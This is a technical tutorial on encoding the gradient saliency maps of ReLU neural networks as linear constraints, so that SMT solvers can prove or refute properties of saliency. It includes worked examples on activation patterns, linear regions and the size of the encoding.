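# Encoding the gradient saliency of a ReLU network as linear constraints for SMT solvers

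## ReLU networks, saliency maps and SMT solvers

A saliency map shows which parts of an input a neural network's output is most sensitive to. The simplest kind displays the derivative of the network's score for a class with respect to each input. For an image classifier, this is a heatmap the size of the image, which engineers use to see whether the classifier responds to, for example, an animal or the background behind it. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), and the derivatives of these networks are simple enough that a question about saliency can be written as linear inequalities. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution, can then answer the question with a proof or a counterexample.

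### The network

A feed-forward neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a sequence of layers. For a greyscale image, the first list holds the brightness of each pixel. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The total, $z$, is the neuron's weighted input. In a ReLU network, the neurons between the input and the final layer then apply the function $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active when $z$ is above 0 and inactive otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed during verification.

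The final layer applies no ReLU. It produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which converts the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax preserves the ranking of the classes, so leaving it out avoids exponentials without changing the predicted label.

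*Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on speeding up the verification of neural networks, contains an example small enough to evaluate by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons with weighted inputs $2x_1$ and $x_1 - x_2$, no biases, and a single output:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = -\max(0,\, 2x_1) + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

At the input (0.3, 0.7) the weighted inputs are 0.6 and −0.4. The first neuron is active, the second is inactive, and the output is −0.6. The sign of a single output can decide between two classes, for example class A if the output is negative and class B otherwise.

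### Saliency from the gradient

The gradient map for deep image classifiers goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a case where the answer is obvious. If the score for a class $c$ were a linear function of the image $I$,

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c,$$

then the size of each weight would tell how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network's score is far from linear. Close to one particular image $I_0$, though, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score at $I_0$:

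$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel with a large derivative is one that needs to change very little to move the score a lot.

Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one pass, however many pixels the image has. It starts at the logit and applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the pixels. Training uses the same procedure to differentiate a measure of error with respect to the weights, but for a saliency map, the weights are fixed and the derivative is with respect to the image. To turn the derivatives into a picture, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each one and, for colour images, kept the largest value across each pixel's colour channels.

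They differentiated the logit rather than the softmax probability. They give the reason when describing a related technique, which generates an image to maximize a class's score. A class's probability can rise just because other classes' scores fall, and they wanted the technique to concentrate on the class in question.

The saliency maps carried information about where objects were. The network was trained on 1.2 million images with class labels but no object positions, yet object outlines derived from its maps reached a 46.4% error rate in the localisation part of a 2013 image recognition challenge. The winning method, which was trained on positions, had an error rate of 29.9%. The 46.4% result is respectable for a by-product of classification, but maps with that error rate do not locate objects reliably.

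Researchers now call the plain derivative the vanilla gradient, to set it apart from more elaborate relatives such as integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a path from a blank input to the real one. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, define it on the logit of whichever class the network predicts. For a proof it is more convenient to fix one class in advance and keep the signs of the derivatives, so that the vanilla gradient of class $c$ at an input $x$ with $n$ entries is the list

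$$G_c(x) = \left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_n}\right).$$

In the two-neuron example, only the first neuron is active at (0.3, 0.7). Near that point the output is $-2x_1$, which doesn't depend on the second input, so the vanilla gradient is (−2, 0).

### Why people want guarantees

That last statement is true only locally. If $x_1$ stays at 0.3 and $x_2$ drops to 0.31, the map is still (−2, 0), so the second input is irrelevant. If $x_2$ drops to 0.29, $x_1 - x_2$ turns positive and the second neuron becomes active. The output near that point is $-x_1 - x_2$ and the map is (−1, −1), so the second input is now as important as the first. Between these two points, the output moves from −0.6 to −0.59 and the label stays at class A.

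Full-size networks do this too. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and looked for imperceptible changes that would alter the saliency map but not the label. When they shifted every pixel up or down by 8 units at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Changes designed to alter the map had a much larger effect. In a picture of a trailer truck, they moved the salient area to a cloud above the truck without changing the classification. The researchers were worried about medical uses, because if a map guides the site of a biopsy, it is a serious problem for two indistinguishable scans with the same diagnosis to have different maps.

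Ghorbani and colleagues explain that the derivative is correct at both inputs, but the network's sensitivities change abruptly from one to the other. A better way of computing the gradient would therefore not help. Training can improve some properties of the maps, but it can worsen others. On a benchmark of small clothing images, Bhusal and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained to resist deliberately perturbed inputs. The second network had sparser vanilla gradients (0.74 against 0.54 on an index where higher means more concentrated), and its maps were more stable under random noise. But it scored worse on a measure of how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits (13.12 against 11.03, where lower is better).

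A network's saliency map can also break down while its predicted label stays the same. Munakata, Urban and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations* by gradually changing the brightness of a handwritten "8". Checking only the label would have counted all of the resulting images as safe. They also point out that the label can stay the same even when a person can no longer see the image.

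Visual inspection is a poor way to judge whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer and working down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change, and the vanilla gradient map did. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same map at every stage, and its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. With two other methods, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute part of this, arguing that the choice of tasks produced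 some of the failures, but they too regard evaluation beyond visual inspection as an unsolved problem.

Experiments like these can find troublesome inputs, but finding none doesn't show that none exist, because the search may have been too weak. Ruling out every such input requires a different kind of tool. ReLU networks are also easy to search badly. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues follows the gradient of the saliency map, which is zero in a ReLU network, so they had to find their perturbations on a smoothed copy of the network and then apply them to the original.

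### What an SMT solver does

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. The "theory" fixes what the symbols mean, for instance by giving + and ≤ their ordinary meaning for real numbers. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines a common input language that most solvers accept.

The relevant theory for ReLU networks is linear real arithmetic. SMT-LIB, the international initiative behind the standard, describes its formulas as "Boolean combinations of inequations between linear polynomials over real variables." A formula can join inequalities such as $2x - 3y \le 5$ with "and", "or" and "not", but cannot multiply one variable by another. Real arithmetic with such multiplication is still decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches an answer. The restriction is there for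 speed, since Barrett and colleagues note that solvers become faster as the permitted formulas become simpler.

Suppose someone claims that whenever $x + y \le 4$ and $x - y \le 2$, it follows that $x \le 3$. The claim covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, so testing pairs will never establish it. Its negation is much more modest. It requires only one pair that meets the conditions and breaks the conclusion:

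$$x + y \le 4 \ \text{ and } \ x - y \le 2$$
$$\text{and } \ x > 3$$

Given these two lines, a solver returns "unsat", for unsatisfiable, because adding the two inequalities in the first line gives $2x \le 6$, which contradicts the second line. No counterexample exists, so the claim is true. If the claim is instead $x \le 2$, the second line becomes $x > 2$, and the solver returns "sat" and, on request, values such as $x = 2.5$ and $y = 1$. Such a solution, called a witness, refutes the claim.

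The same method works for any claim of the form "for all inputs, if P then Q". The solver searches for one input where P holds and Q does not. The standard gives the general principle that a formula is valid in a theory exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable there. A solver can also return a third response, "unknown", which is not evidence for or against the claim. It means the search ended without a conclusion, perhaps because time or memory ran out or because the solver's method is incomplete.

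Anyone can check a "sat" answer by substituting the witness's values into the constraints. An "unsat" answer covers every possible input, so accepting it requires trusting the solver's reasoning. The standard therefore also includes a command that requests a proof.

Network verification follows this pattern. The query describes the permitted inputs and the undesirable output, and the solver looks for a permitted input that produces such an output. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that "sat" comes with a counterexample to the desired property and "unsat" means that the property holds. For the two-neuron network, *Learning to Split* takes inputs with $x_1$ between −1 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and counts an output of −0.5 or less as undesirable. The query is satisfiable because the input (0.3, 0.7) gives an output of −0.6.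 If the undesirable outputs were instead those above 0, the answer would be "unsat", since $x_2$ is never negative here and $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ therefore never exceeds $\max(0, 2x_1)$. In 2017 *Reluplex* added ReLU constraints to an SMT solver for linear real arithmetic and tested the solver on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

### The question about saliency

Most verification of image classifiers checks whether every input within a small distance of one image receives the same label. Le (2024), in *Verifying Explanations for Neural Networks*, objects that the regions such proofs cover are minuscule compared with the whole input space. A saliency map, by contrast, is available for any input, but it is produced after the prediction and is hard to judge. Le proposed combining verification and explanation by making the explanation part of the property to prove.

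Le, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Saliency Maps*, did this for the vanilla gradient, under the name saliency-robustness. Take a set $X$ of permitted inputs, a condition $C$ on the vanilla gradient, and a label $\ell$. The property is

$$\text{for every } x \in X: \ \text{if } G_c(x) \text{ meets } C, \text{ then the network assigns } x \text{ the label } \ell.$$

The condition might require large positive derivatives for certain pixels and derivatives near zero for others. It doesn't include a reference image, so the same claim covers two inputs that look nothing alike if both their maps meet the condition. The implication runs in only one direction, so other inputs with label $\ell$ may have quite different maps. Le and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data and handwritten digits, using two existing network verifiers together.

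In the two-neuron network, one can check by hand that every input with the map (−2, 0) gets class A. That map arises only when the first neuron is active and the second is not. The output is then $-2x_1$ with $x_1$ above 0, which is negative, so the class is A. A larger network requires a solver, which takes the negation of the property and searches for an $x$ in $X$ whose vanilla gradient meets $C$ and whose label is not $\ell$. Such a witness would be an actual image with the specified kind of map and the wrong label. Linear real arithmetic has no symbol for a derivative, so the encoding must first express $G_c(x)$ in linear inequalities.

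## Why the gradient is constant for each activation pattern

A ReLU either keeps its weighted input or replaces it with zero, which is the same as multiplying it by 1 or by 0. The activation pattern determines which multiplier each ReLU uses. The network therefore computes the same linear function plus a constant for all inputs that share a pattern, so its gradient is the same for all of them.

### An example with four patterns

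The following network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Its logits for two classes, A and B, are

$$A = 2h_1 + h_2, \qquad B = 0.5.$$

At the input (0.6, 0.2), the weighted inputs are 0.4 and −0.2, so only the first neuron is active. Logit A is therefore 0.8, which is greater than 0.5, and the network predicts class A.

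To get the gradient, give each neuron a gate. The gate $\delta$ is a Boolean variable that is true when the neuron is active, and in arithmetic true counts as 1 and false as 0. Then $\max(0, z) = \delta z$ for every $z$, and

$$A = 2\delta_1 (x_1 - x_2) + \delta_2 (x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

At (0.6, 0.2) the gates are $\delta_1 = 1$ and $\delta_2 = 0$, which leaves $A = 2x_1 - 2x_2$ and a gradient of (2, −2). The input affects the gradient only by determining which neurons are active, so any other input that activates the first neuron and not the second has the same formula for $A$ and the same gradient. The list of gates, here (1, 0), is the activation pattern, and the inputs that share it make up a linear region.

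Collecting the terms for each input gives the gradient of A for all patterns at once:

$$G_A = (2\delta_1 + \delta_2,\; -2\delta_1 + \delta_2)$$

| Pattern $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ | Linear region | Logit A | Gradient of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | $0$ | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | $2x_1 - 2x_2$ | (2, −2) |
| (0, 1) | $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | (1, 1) |
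| (1, 1) | $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | $3x_1 - x_2 - 1$ | (3, −1) |

The regions are the four triangles formed by the diagonals of the input square. Logit B is constant, so its gradient is (0, 0) everywhere.

### The formula for any depth

The same substitution works however many layers there are. Suppose the network has $L$ layers, the last of which produces the logits, and let $W^{(\ell)}$ and $b^{(\ell)}$ be the weights and biases of layer $\ell$. Put the gates of hidden layer $\ell$ on the diagonal of a square matrix $D^{(\ell)}$, with zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by $D^{(\ell)}$ keeps the values of active neurons and erases the rest, so if $h$ is the output of the previous layer, the output of layer $\ell$ is $D^{(\ell)}(W^{(\ell)}h + b^{(\ell)})$. Chaining the layers together gives the list of logits:

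$$S(x) = W^{(L)} D^{(L-1)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)}\, x + \beta$$

The constant $\beta$ is what the biases contribute after passing through the later layers. It depends on the gates, but within one linear region it doesn't depend on $x$. If $w_c$ is the row of $W^{(L)}$ that belongs to class $c$, the vanilla gradient is

$$G_c = w_c\, D^{(L-1)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)}.$$

The weights are fixed, so the input can influence the right-hand side only through the gates. Each activation pattern therefore has exactly one gradient. For the example network the product is

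$$G_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \delta_2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which multiplies out to the expression above the table.

Backpropagation evaluates the product from left to right. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) writes it as a recursion that multiplies by the gates and then by the weights at each hidden layer.

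Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, give another way to read the formula: the derivative is a sum over all paths from one input to the logit through one neuron per hidden layer. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active, and zero otherwise. When both neurons of the example network are active, $x_1$ reaches logit A through $h_1$ with weights 1 and 2 and through $h_2$ with weights 1 and 1, so the derivative is 2 + 1 = 3. In one of their examples, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, one inactive neuron in the second layer leaves six of the nine paths.

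The argument also applies to convolutions and average pooling, which are linear operations and so only change the structure of the weight matrices. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, can be rewritten with ReLUs, since $\max(a, b) = b + \max(0, a - b)$. Leaky ReLUs multiply negative values by a small number instead of 0, so the gradient is still constant for each pattern. The argument does not cover smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because their slope varies continuously and there is no finite list of gradients to work through.

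### Piecewise linear output, piecewise constant gradient

The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input, so the gradient is piecewise constant. It doesn't change inside a linear region, but it can jump at the boundary to the next. In the example network, the gradient of A jumps from (0, 0) to (2, −2) when an input near (0.3, 0.3) moves from just above the line $x_1 = x_2$ to just below it.

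Logit A doesn't jump at the boundary. A neuron switches where its weighted input is 0, and multiplying 0 by either gate value gives 0, so the formulas on the two sides agree there. The neuron's slope need not be 0 at that point, so the gradient can jump. In this network, switching on the first neuron always adds 2·(1, −1) to the gradient, whether or not the second neuron is active. In a deeper network, the size of the jump also depends on which neurons in other layers are active, because they determine which paths contribute to the gradient.

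A single gradient computation therefore gives the saliency map for a whole region. So when Munakata and colleagues expect the map to stay unchanged, as under a change of brightness, their verifier samples only one point in each region. They also note that their measure of how far a map has drifted changes in discrete steps.

The saliency map is constant on each region when it is computed from the logits, but not when it is computed from softmax probabilities. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p_A$ is $p_A(1 - p_A)(G_A - G_B)$, and $p_A$ varies within a region. For example, the inputs (0.25, 0) and (0.9, 0) both have the pattern (1, 0) and the logit gradient (2, −2), but the gradient of $p_A$ is (0.5, −0.5) at one and about (0.34, −0.34) at the other.

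### Linear regions are polytopes

A solver can use the gradient formula only if it can also determine which inputs belong to a pattern. This is easy in the first hidden layer. A neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is active when $w \cdot x + b > 0$. The inputs that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three).

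Neurons in later layers receive the outputs of other ReLUs, so their weighted inputs are generally not linear in $x$. They become linear once the gates of all the earlier layers are fixed, by the same substitution as before. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, two hidden layers and no biases. The weighted inputs of the first hidden layer are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. If $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the outputs of that layer, the weighted inputs of the second are $-h_1 + h_2 - h_3$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. The network's output is the second layer's first output, minus its second, plus its third.

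In one pattern, the first two neurons of each layer are active and the third is inactive. In the first layer this requires $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 > 0$, and the outputs are then $x_1$, $x_2$ and 0. The weighted inputs of the second layer become $-x_1 + x_2$, $x_2$ and 0, so the pattern adds one new condition, $x_2 > x_1$, and the region is the wedge where $x_2 > x_1 > 0$. The output there is $(-x_1 + x_2) - x_2 = -x_1$, with gradient (−1, 0). If the first neuron in the first layer were inactive instead, the second layer's first weighted input would be just $x_2$, and the new condition would be different.

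A pattern therefore amounts to one linear inequality per neuron, and its linear region is the intersection of the corresponding half-spaces. If the permitted inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, this region is a polytope. Because active means $z > 0$ and inactive means $z \le 0$, every input belongs to exactly one region, though the polytope may lack some of its faces. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show how to write the inequalities down from a single input $x_0$. If a neuron's weighted input has value $z_0$ and gradient $g$ at $x_0$, it equals $z_0 + g \cdot (x - x_0)$ throughout the region.

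Polytopes are convex, meaning the straight line between any two points in one stays inside it. So if two images have the same activation pattern, every blend of the two also has that pattern and the same saliency map.

The half-space description holds for one pattern at a time. Across the whole input space, a deeper neuron's boundary can have a complicated shape, because it bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The boundaries of the first-layer neurons are three straight lines that cut the plane into seven regions. The second-layer neuron's boundary passes through six of these regions and closes into a ring, with the neuron inactive inside and active outside. Within each of the seven regions,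 a single linear inequality describes where the neuron is active, but no single linear inequality does so for the whole plane.

### Inputs exactly on a boundary

A ReLU has no derivative at $z = 0$ because its slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. At the input (0.3, 0.3) of the example network, a small increase in $x_1$ raises logit A at a rate of 2, while a small decrease leaves A at 0, so the gradient of A doesn't exist there.

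ReLU has no derivative at zero, but TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use 0 there, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021). Convex analysis allows any value from 0 to 1. The libraries' choice matches the definition of an active neuron as one with $z$ above 0. If the gate is false at $z = 0$, the matrix formula gives the same saliency map as the software would in exact arithmetic. At (0.3, 0.3), that map is (0, 0).

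The map returned at a boundary can be wrong even where the true derivative exists. Jordan and Dimakis write the function $f(x) = x$ as $2x - \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but at $x = 0$ PyTorch treats both ReLUs as flat and returns 2. They also prove that such cases are exceptional. For all weights and biases outside a set of zero volume, backpropagation with any slope from 0 to 1 at the kinks returns either a gradient found arbitrarily close to the input or a weighted average of several such gradients.

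A solver may return any point that satisfies the formula, including one on a boundary, even though the inputs at which a logit has no derivative occupy no volume. Some encodings let the gate take either value at $z = 0$, so a boundary point belongs to several patterns at once. In the example network, no input with $x_1 \le x_2$ has the map (2, −2) under the libraries' convention. With one of these encodings, the solver could still return (0.3, 0.3) as a witness with that map, but running the network on that input would not reproduce it.

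Exact zeros also occur in ordinary computation because computers round numbers. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a digit-recognition network from the same starting weights on the same data, setting the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. In theory, the choice should almost never matter. The copies stayed identical until the 65th training step, when a neuron's weighted input came out as exactly 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, and then they diverged. With randomly drawn weights in a network of three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the choice affected at least one gradient in 40% of draws at 32-bit precision, in every draw at 16-bit and in none at 64-bit. They differentiated with respect to weights, but the same zeros affect a saliency map because backpropagation to the pixels uses the same gates.

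### How many patterns there are

With $n$ hidden neurons there are $2^n$ possible lists of gates. All four lists occur in the example network, but in larger networks many match no input because their inequalities contradict each other. If one neuron is active when $x_1 > 0.3$ and another when $x_1 > 0.7$, no input can activate the second without the first. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues point out in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) that such conflicts are common when a network has many more neurons than inputs.

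In a network with two inputs and a single hidden layer, each neuron splits the input plane along a line, and $n$ lines in general position cut the plane into exactly $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ regions. Twenty neurons give 211 regions, compared with about a million conceivable activation patterns. Xu and colleagues trained a network of this size and found 91 regions inside the square they studied. Another of their networks, with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, had 41 regions, compared with 32,768 conceivable patterns.

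Depth could in principle raise the count enormously, since a boundary that bends can cross the others many times. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that this doesn't happen in typical networks. Under mild assumptions on randomly drawn weights and biases, they prove that a network with $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs has on average at most

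$$\frac{(Tn)^{d}}{d!} \ \text{ regions per unit of volume if } n \ge d,$$
$$2^{n} \ \text{ if } n \le d,$$

where $T$ is a constant that reflects how steep the network is and how its biases are spread. The number of layers does not appear in the bound. The reason is easiest to see with one input. A new region begins only where some neuron's weighted input crosses zero, and a neuron can contribute many crossings only if its weighted input swings back and forth around zero. Random weights rarely cause this, and gradient descent seems to have difficulty learning it.

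Their measurements agree with this. They trained networks of various shapes on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices through the input space. For a network with $n$ neurons, the count started near $n^2/2$, dipped slightly and then recovered over 20 passes through the data. In a network with 96 neurons, a line through the input space crossed roughly 96 regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), by the same two researchers, had reported the same pattern along lines. They also tried to increase the number of regions by training a 96-neuron network to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. It started with about 4,608 regions, as predicted, and training increased that by at most a small factor, leaving it far below the roughly $8 \times 10^{28}$ possible lists of gates for 96 neurons.

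These savings shrink as the number of inputs grows, because $d$ is the exponent in the bound. Gaines and Bi counted every region of small trained networks, using a program that crosses from each region to its neighbours. Networks with four layers of 16 neurons had an average of about 624,000 regions with four inputs and about 5 million with five, about eight times as many. For a network with 128 neurons and eight inputs, they stopped the search after 8 million regions.

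Image classifiers have far more inputs than that. A 96-neuron network that classifies MNIST digits has fewer neurons than inputs, so Hanin and Rolnick's bound for it is $2^{96}$, which doesn't rule out any activation patterns. The low counts come from lines and two-dimensional slices, but a property that covers all images has to hold outside those slices too. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports exact counts over the full range of pixel values, but only for MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons.

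Real images also rarely share a region. Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer network that classified 98% of MNIST test digits correctly, and found that each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different region. The median distance from an image to the nearest boundary of its region was 0.0006. Training the network to enlarge the regions raised the median distance to 0.0092 at the same accuracy, but the images still occupied 9,986 regions.

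Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature, so counts from different papers are not always comparable. Hanin and Rolnick, for instance, call the set of inputs that share a pattern an activation region, and use "linear region" for a connected set on which the gradient is constant, which can span several patterns. In the six-neuron network of Stargalla and colleagues, seven of the 64 possible patterns occur. Two of these seven activation regions are rays with no area, and the other five have only three different gradients among them, so there can be fewer distinct saliency maps than patterns. Counting the regions exactly is intractable in general under all six definitions. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of every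 problem whose solutions are quick to check.

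## Writing the network and its gradient as linear constraints

When the activation pattern is known, the gradient is a fixed vector and the linear region is defined by a list of inequalities. But the pattern isn't known before the solver finds a witness, and checking all $2^n$ patterns is impractical for all but the smallest networks. A single formula can cover every pattern instead. It has a variable for each intermediate value and a constraint for each step of the computation, first from the inputs to the logits and then from one logit back to the inputs.

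### The forward pass

Each hidden neuron gets three variables: its weighted input $z$, its output $h$ and its gate $\delta$. The first constraint computes the weighted input from the outputs $h'$ of the layer below:

$$z = w \cdot h' + b$$

The weights are constants, so no variable multiplies another and the equation is linear. The second constraint applies the ReLU by listing its two cases:

$$(\delta \text{ and } z > 0 \text{ and } h = z) \ \text{ or } \ (\text{not } \delta \text{ and } z \le 0 \text{ and } h = 0)$$

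Each logit gets an equation like the first one and no ReLU. Joining all these constraints with "and" gives the forward encoding.

In the example network, the first neuron has $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$. At the input (0.6, 0.2), $z_1 = 0.4$, which rules out the second case, so $\delta_1$ is true and $h_1 = 0.4$. The same reasoning applies to each neuron in turn, so the input values determine every other variable. The formula therefore has exactly one solution for each permitted input, and that solution corresponds to the network's run on that input.

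*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) uses this encoding with a general SMT solver. Its formula combines the network, the permitted range of each input, and the requirement that some other logit exceeds that of a given class. The paper writes the ReLU as an if-then-else term, which states the two cases more compactly. It also mentions the option of leaving out the auxiliary variables and substituting each neuron's expression wherever its value is needed. Every neuron in the next layer then needs its own copy of the expression, so the length of the solver's input multiplies with each layer unless the input shares the copies.

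### Why the matrix formula doesn't fit

If the network has only one hidden layer, we can add the gradient formula from the previous section to these constraints unchanged, because each gate multiplies only a constant. In the example network, the gradient of logit A is $(2\delta_1 + \delta_2,\; -2\delta_1 + \delta_2)$.

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses the formula to prove that a network's output never falls when certain inputs rise, for example that an admissions model never marks an applicant down for a higher test score. This holds if the output's derivative with respect to the test score is never negative. For a network with one hidden layer, the derivative is a weighted sum of gates, so the paper uses a solver to find its minimum over all permitted inputs.

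A second hidden layer breaks the formula. Suppose the example network gets a third neuron, which takes the outputs of the first two, and logit A now depends on that neuron alone:

$$h_3 = \max(0,\, 2h_1 + h_2 - 0.5), \qquad A = 3h_3$$

The gradient of A becomes

$$G_A = (6\delta_3\delta_1 + 3\delta_3\delta_2,\; -6\delta_3\delta_1 + 3\delta_3\delta_2).$$

The product $\delta_3\delta_1$ appears because $x_1$ can affect A through the first neuron only if the first and third neurons are both active. Linear arithmetic does not allow a product of two variables.

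Since the gates are Boolean, the product is 1 exactly when both are true, so a new Boolean variable could stand for "$\delta_3$ and $\delta_1$". Liu and colleagues write out this solution for any depth and reject it. Each path through the hidden layers has its own product of gates, so each needs a new variable. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons have only 60 gates, but 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths. Liu and colleagues judged even a network of this size too large for current solvers to handle in an hour.

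To get around this, they cut a deep network into two-layer blocks and checked each block separately. If no block's outputs fall when its inputs rise, the same is true of the whole network. But the whole network can have this property even when some blocks don't, so they also had to train the network to make every block pass. This method doesn't work for saliency conditions in general, because a condition such as "the derivative for this pixel is at least 2" depends on the whole network and can't be checked block by block.

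### The backward pass

Backpropagation avoids the path products by summing the contributions of many paths before moving to the next layer. The encoding can do the same with two more real variables for each hidden neuron. The variable $u$ is the derivative of the chosen logit with respect to the neuron's output $h$, and $v$ is the derivative with respect to its weighted input $z$. The ReLU's slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, so $v = \delta u$.

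This is still a product of two variables, since $u$ depends on the gates in the layers above. But it has only two possible values, and the solver can treat them as cases, as it did for $\delta z$ in the forward pass:

$$(\delta \text{ and } v = u) \ \text{ or } \ (\text{not } \delta \text{ and } v = 0)$$

For class $c$ in a network with $L$ layers, the whole backward pass is as follows, where $u^{(\ell)}$ and $v^{(\ell)}$ collect the variables of layer $\ell$:

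1. In the last hidden layer, set $u^{(L-1)}$ to $w_c$, the weights that connect the layer to logit $c$.
2. In each hidden layer, set each neuron's $v$ to $u$ if its gate is true and to 0 otherwise.
3. Multiply by the transposed weights to reach the layer below: $u^{(\ell-1)} = (W^{(\ell)})^{T} v^{(\ell)}$.
4. After the first hidden layer, the same multiplication gives the gradient with respect to the inputs: $g = (W^{(1)})^{T} v^{(1)}$.

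The biases do not appear, because adding a constant doesn't change a derivative.

For the three-neuron network, the steps are

$$u_3 = 3, \qquad v_3 = 3 \text{ if } \delta_3, \text{ else } 0$$
$$u_1 = 2v_3, \qquad u_2 = v_3$$
$$v_1 = u_1 \text{ if } \delta_1, \text{ else } 0, \qquad v_2 = u_2 \text{ if } \delta_2, \text{ else } 0$$
$$g_1 = v_1 + v_2, \qquad g_2 = -v_1 + v_2$$

At (0.6, 0.2), the first and third neurons are active, so $v_3 = 3$, $u_1 = 6$, $v_1 = 6$ and $v_2 = 0$, and the gradient is (6, −6). At (0.3, 0.2), the third neuron's weighted input is −0.3, so $v_3 = 0$ and every variable below it, including the gradient, is also zero. No line of the encoding multiplies two variables.

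The backward pass uses the gates from the forward pass. The sign of $z$ determines each gate, and the gate determines both $h$ and $v$. Sharing the gates ensures that the formula describes the gradient at the input the solver has chosen. Otherwise, the solver could combine the logits of one input with the gradient of another.

### The size of the formula

The table gives the counts for a network with $n$ hidden neurons, $d$ inputs and $k$ classes.

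| | Forward pass | Backward pass for one class |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean variables | $n$ | 0 |
| Real variables | $d + 2n + k$ | $2n + d$ |
| Linear equations | $n + k$ | $n + d$ |
| Two-case constraints | $n$ | $n$ |

The permitted range of the inputs adds $2d$ inequalities. An MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, 96 hidden neurons and ten classes needs 96 Boolean and 986 real variables for the forward pass, and 976 more real variables for the gradient of one logit. Arranging the 96 neurons in two layers of 48 gives 2,304 paths from each input to a logit, and four layers of 24 give 331,776, but the number of variables is the same for any arrangement.

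Most of the formula's length comes from the weights. A fully connected layer from 784 pixels to 48 neurons has 37,632 weights, and each appears once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. Adding the gradient of one class therefore roughly doubles the length.

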